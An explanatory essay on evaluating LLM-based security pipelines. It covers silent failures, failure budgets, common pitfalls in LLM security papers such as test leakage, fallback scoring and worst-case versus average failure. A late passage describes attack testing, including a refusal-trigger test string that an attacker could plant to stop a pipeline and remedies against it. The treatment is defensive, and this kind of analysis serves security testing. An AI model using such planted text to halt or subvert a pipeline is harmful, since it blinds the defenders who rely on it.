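In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines the term as a condition in which a system is failing, its measurements look normal and no other signal reveals the problem. She calls the blindness incidental when a useful signal exists but nobody collects it, as when a dashboard counts HTTP errors and ignores stop reasons. A team can fix this by adding a monitor. The blindness is structural when no available signal separates failure from success. For example, if software trims a log and nobody keeps the original, the team has nothing to compare the model's input with.

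Bajaj classified 53% of 36 incidents from public records as silent. The incidents cover many uses of automated systems and include a lawyer's invented court cases and a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office. The figure is 52% when it includes 14 composite cases that she constructed from anonymised patterns. The real share of silent failures could be much higher, because an incident that nobody noticed can't appear in public records.

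She proposes that teams set a failure budget, a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests. The limit is 1 for decisions with serious consequences, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. More severe failures count for more, so a critical failure counts as three medium ones. In the made-up company, 100 medium failures in 50,000 calls come to 2 per 1,000, which is double the strictest budget. Measured per alert instead of per call, the same failures come to 10 per 1,000, or ten times that budget. A team therefore has to choose the unit before it looks at the results.

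The budget also counts only failures that someone has observed, so a pipeline that detects none of its failures will appear to be well within its limit. Bajaj's worked example contains a mistake. It lists a weighted total of 5 failures in 100,000 requests as using 50% of the strictest budget and gives this the status "warning". By her formula, the share is 5%, which counts as healthy.

Published research has similar problems. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, looking for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one. Some concern training, such as unverified data from the internet or too much text written by other models. Others distort the results directly:

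- Test material leaks into the training data, or the model exploits a clue that has nothing to do with the task.
- Another model labels the answers, and nobody checks its labels.
- The input doesn't fit in the context window, which definitely, partly or probably affected a third of the papers.
- The researchers use one unsuitable prompt throughout, or apply a result from one model to others they didn't test.
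- The paper doesn't identify the exact model, which was a problem throughout 74% of the papers.

Leaking test cases into the training data can raise a model's score substantially. In three experiments on detecting vulnerable code, adding a fifth of the test cases to the training data raised the F1 score by roughly 0.08 to 0.11. A security team can make the same mistake by tuning a model on last month's alerts and then testing it on some of the same alerts. The papers are old by the standards of the field, and newer models have much larger context windows, but a larger window doesn't fix test leakage or a paper's failure to name the model it tested.

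A fallback creates a further ambiguity, because the score may belong to two models. Suppose a classifier blocks 20% of the cases in a test. The first model is right on 90% of those it answers, and the backup is right on 60% of the rest. The combined score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Without a backup, the pipeline would score 72% if blocked cases count as wrong. Leaving them out would give 90%, which is the first model's accuracy on the cases that the classifier let through. The 84% is the pipeline's score with its backup. None of these figures measures how accurate the first model would be on the blocked cases.

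Inspect can record which model produced each answer and how often a fallback occurred in each test case. Reporting the share of blocked cases beside the score is just as important. If the classifier blocked 60% of requests during an intrusion and each model stayed as accurate as before, the combined score would fall from 84% to 72%.

### Average failure and the worst case

Ordinary testing and attack testing measure different quantities. Let P(x) be how often an input x occurs in normal work, and F(x) the chance that the pipeline fails on it. Then

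average failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x)

worst case = the highest F(x) among the inputs an attacker can produce

Suppose one input always makes the pipeline miss an attack but occurs in only one call in a million. The made-up company would encounter it about once every 20 days, and a test of 300 random calls would almost certainly not include it. An attacker who discovered it could use it in every attack. The 1% limit from 300 clean trials would not cover those attacks, because it applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test cases.

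Attack testing has the opposite limitation. A team might find that none of 50 hostile files fools the model. The team still wouldn't know how often the model invents a fact about a normal login, or how often the provider blocks a legitimate malware analysis, because the 50 files aren't a sample of the model's normal work.

One objection is that an attacker can benefit from almost any failure, so a thorough attack test should find the same faults. Anthropic's former test text supports this. Developers used it to check that their programs could handle a refusal, and Frichette described it as a way for an attacker to stop a pipeline, but both uses expose the same missing code for handling refusals. Several of Frichette's remedies, such as detecting the refusal, resetting the conversation and switching to a fixed rule or a person, would also help with an ordinary block. And if a team can prove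 that its program never closes an alert without a complete analysis, the proof holds whether or not an attacker caused the failure.

The objection holds for faults in the surrounding program, but a fix for an attack can leave the ordinary failure in place. Frichette also recommends filtering the test text out of the model's input. A team that did only this would pass a repeat of the attack test, but its pipeline would still mishandle every genuine block. Only one of the about 25 kinds of failure in Bajaj's taxonomy is an attack through the model's input. This counts categories rather than incidents, but it gives some idea of how much a test limited to such attacks could miss.

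Attack tests also don't provide the rates a team needs for planning. One successful attack can show that a backup is necessary, but not whether the backup will receive five requests an hour or 300, how many analysts the queue needs, or whether a new model invents facts more often than the old one. The team needs a representative sample of its own work, and a separate sample from real intrusions, to answer those questions.
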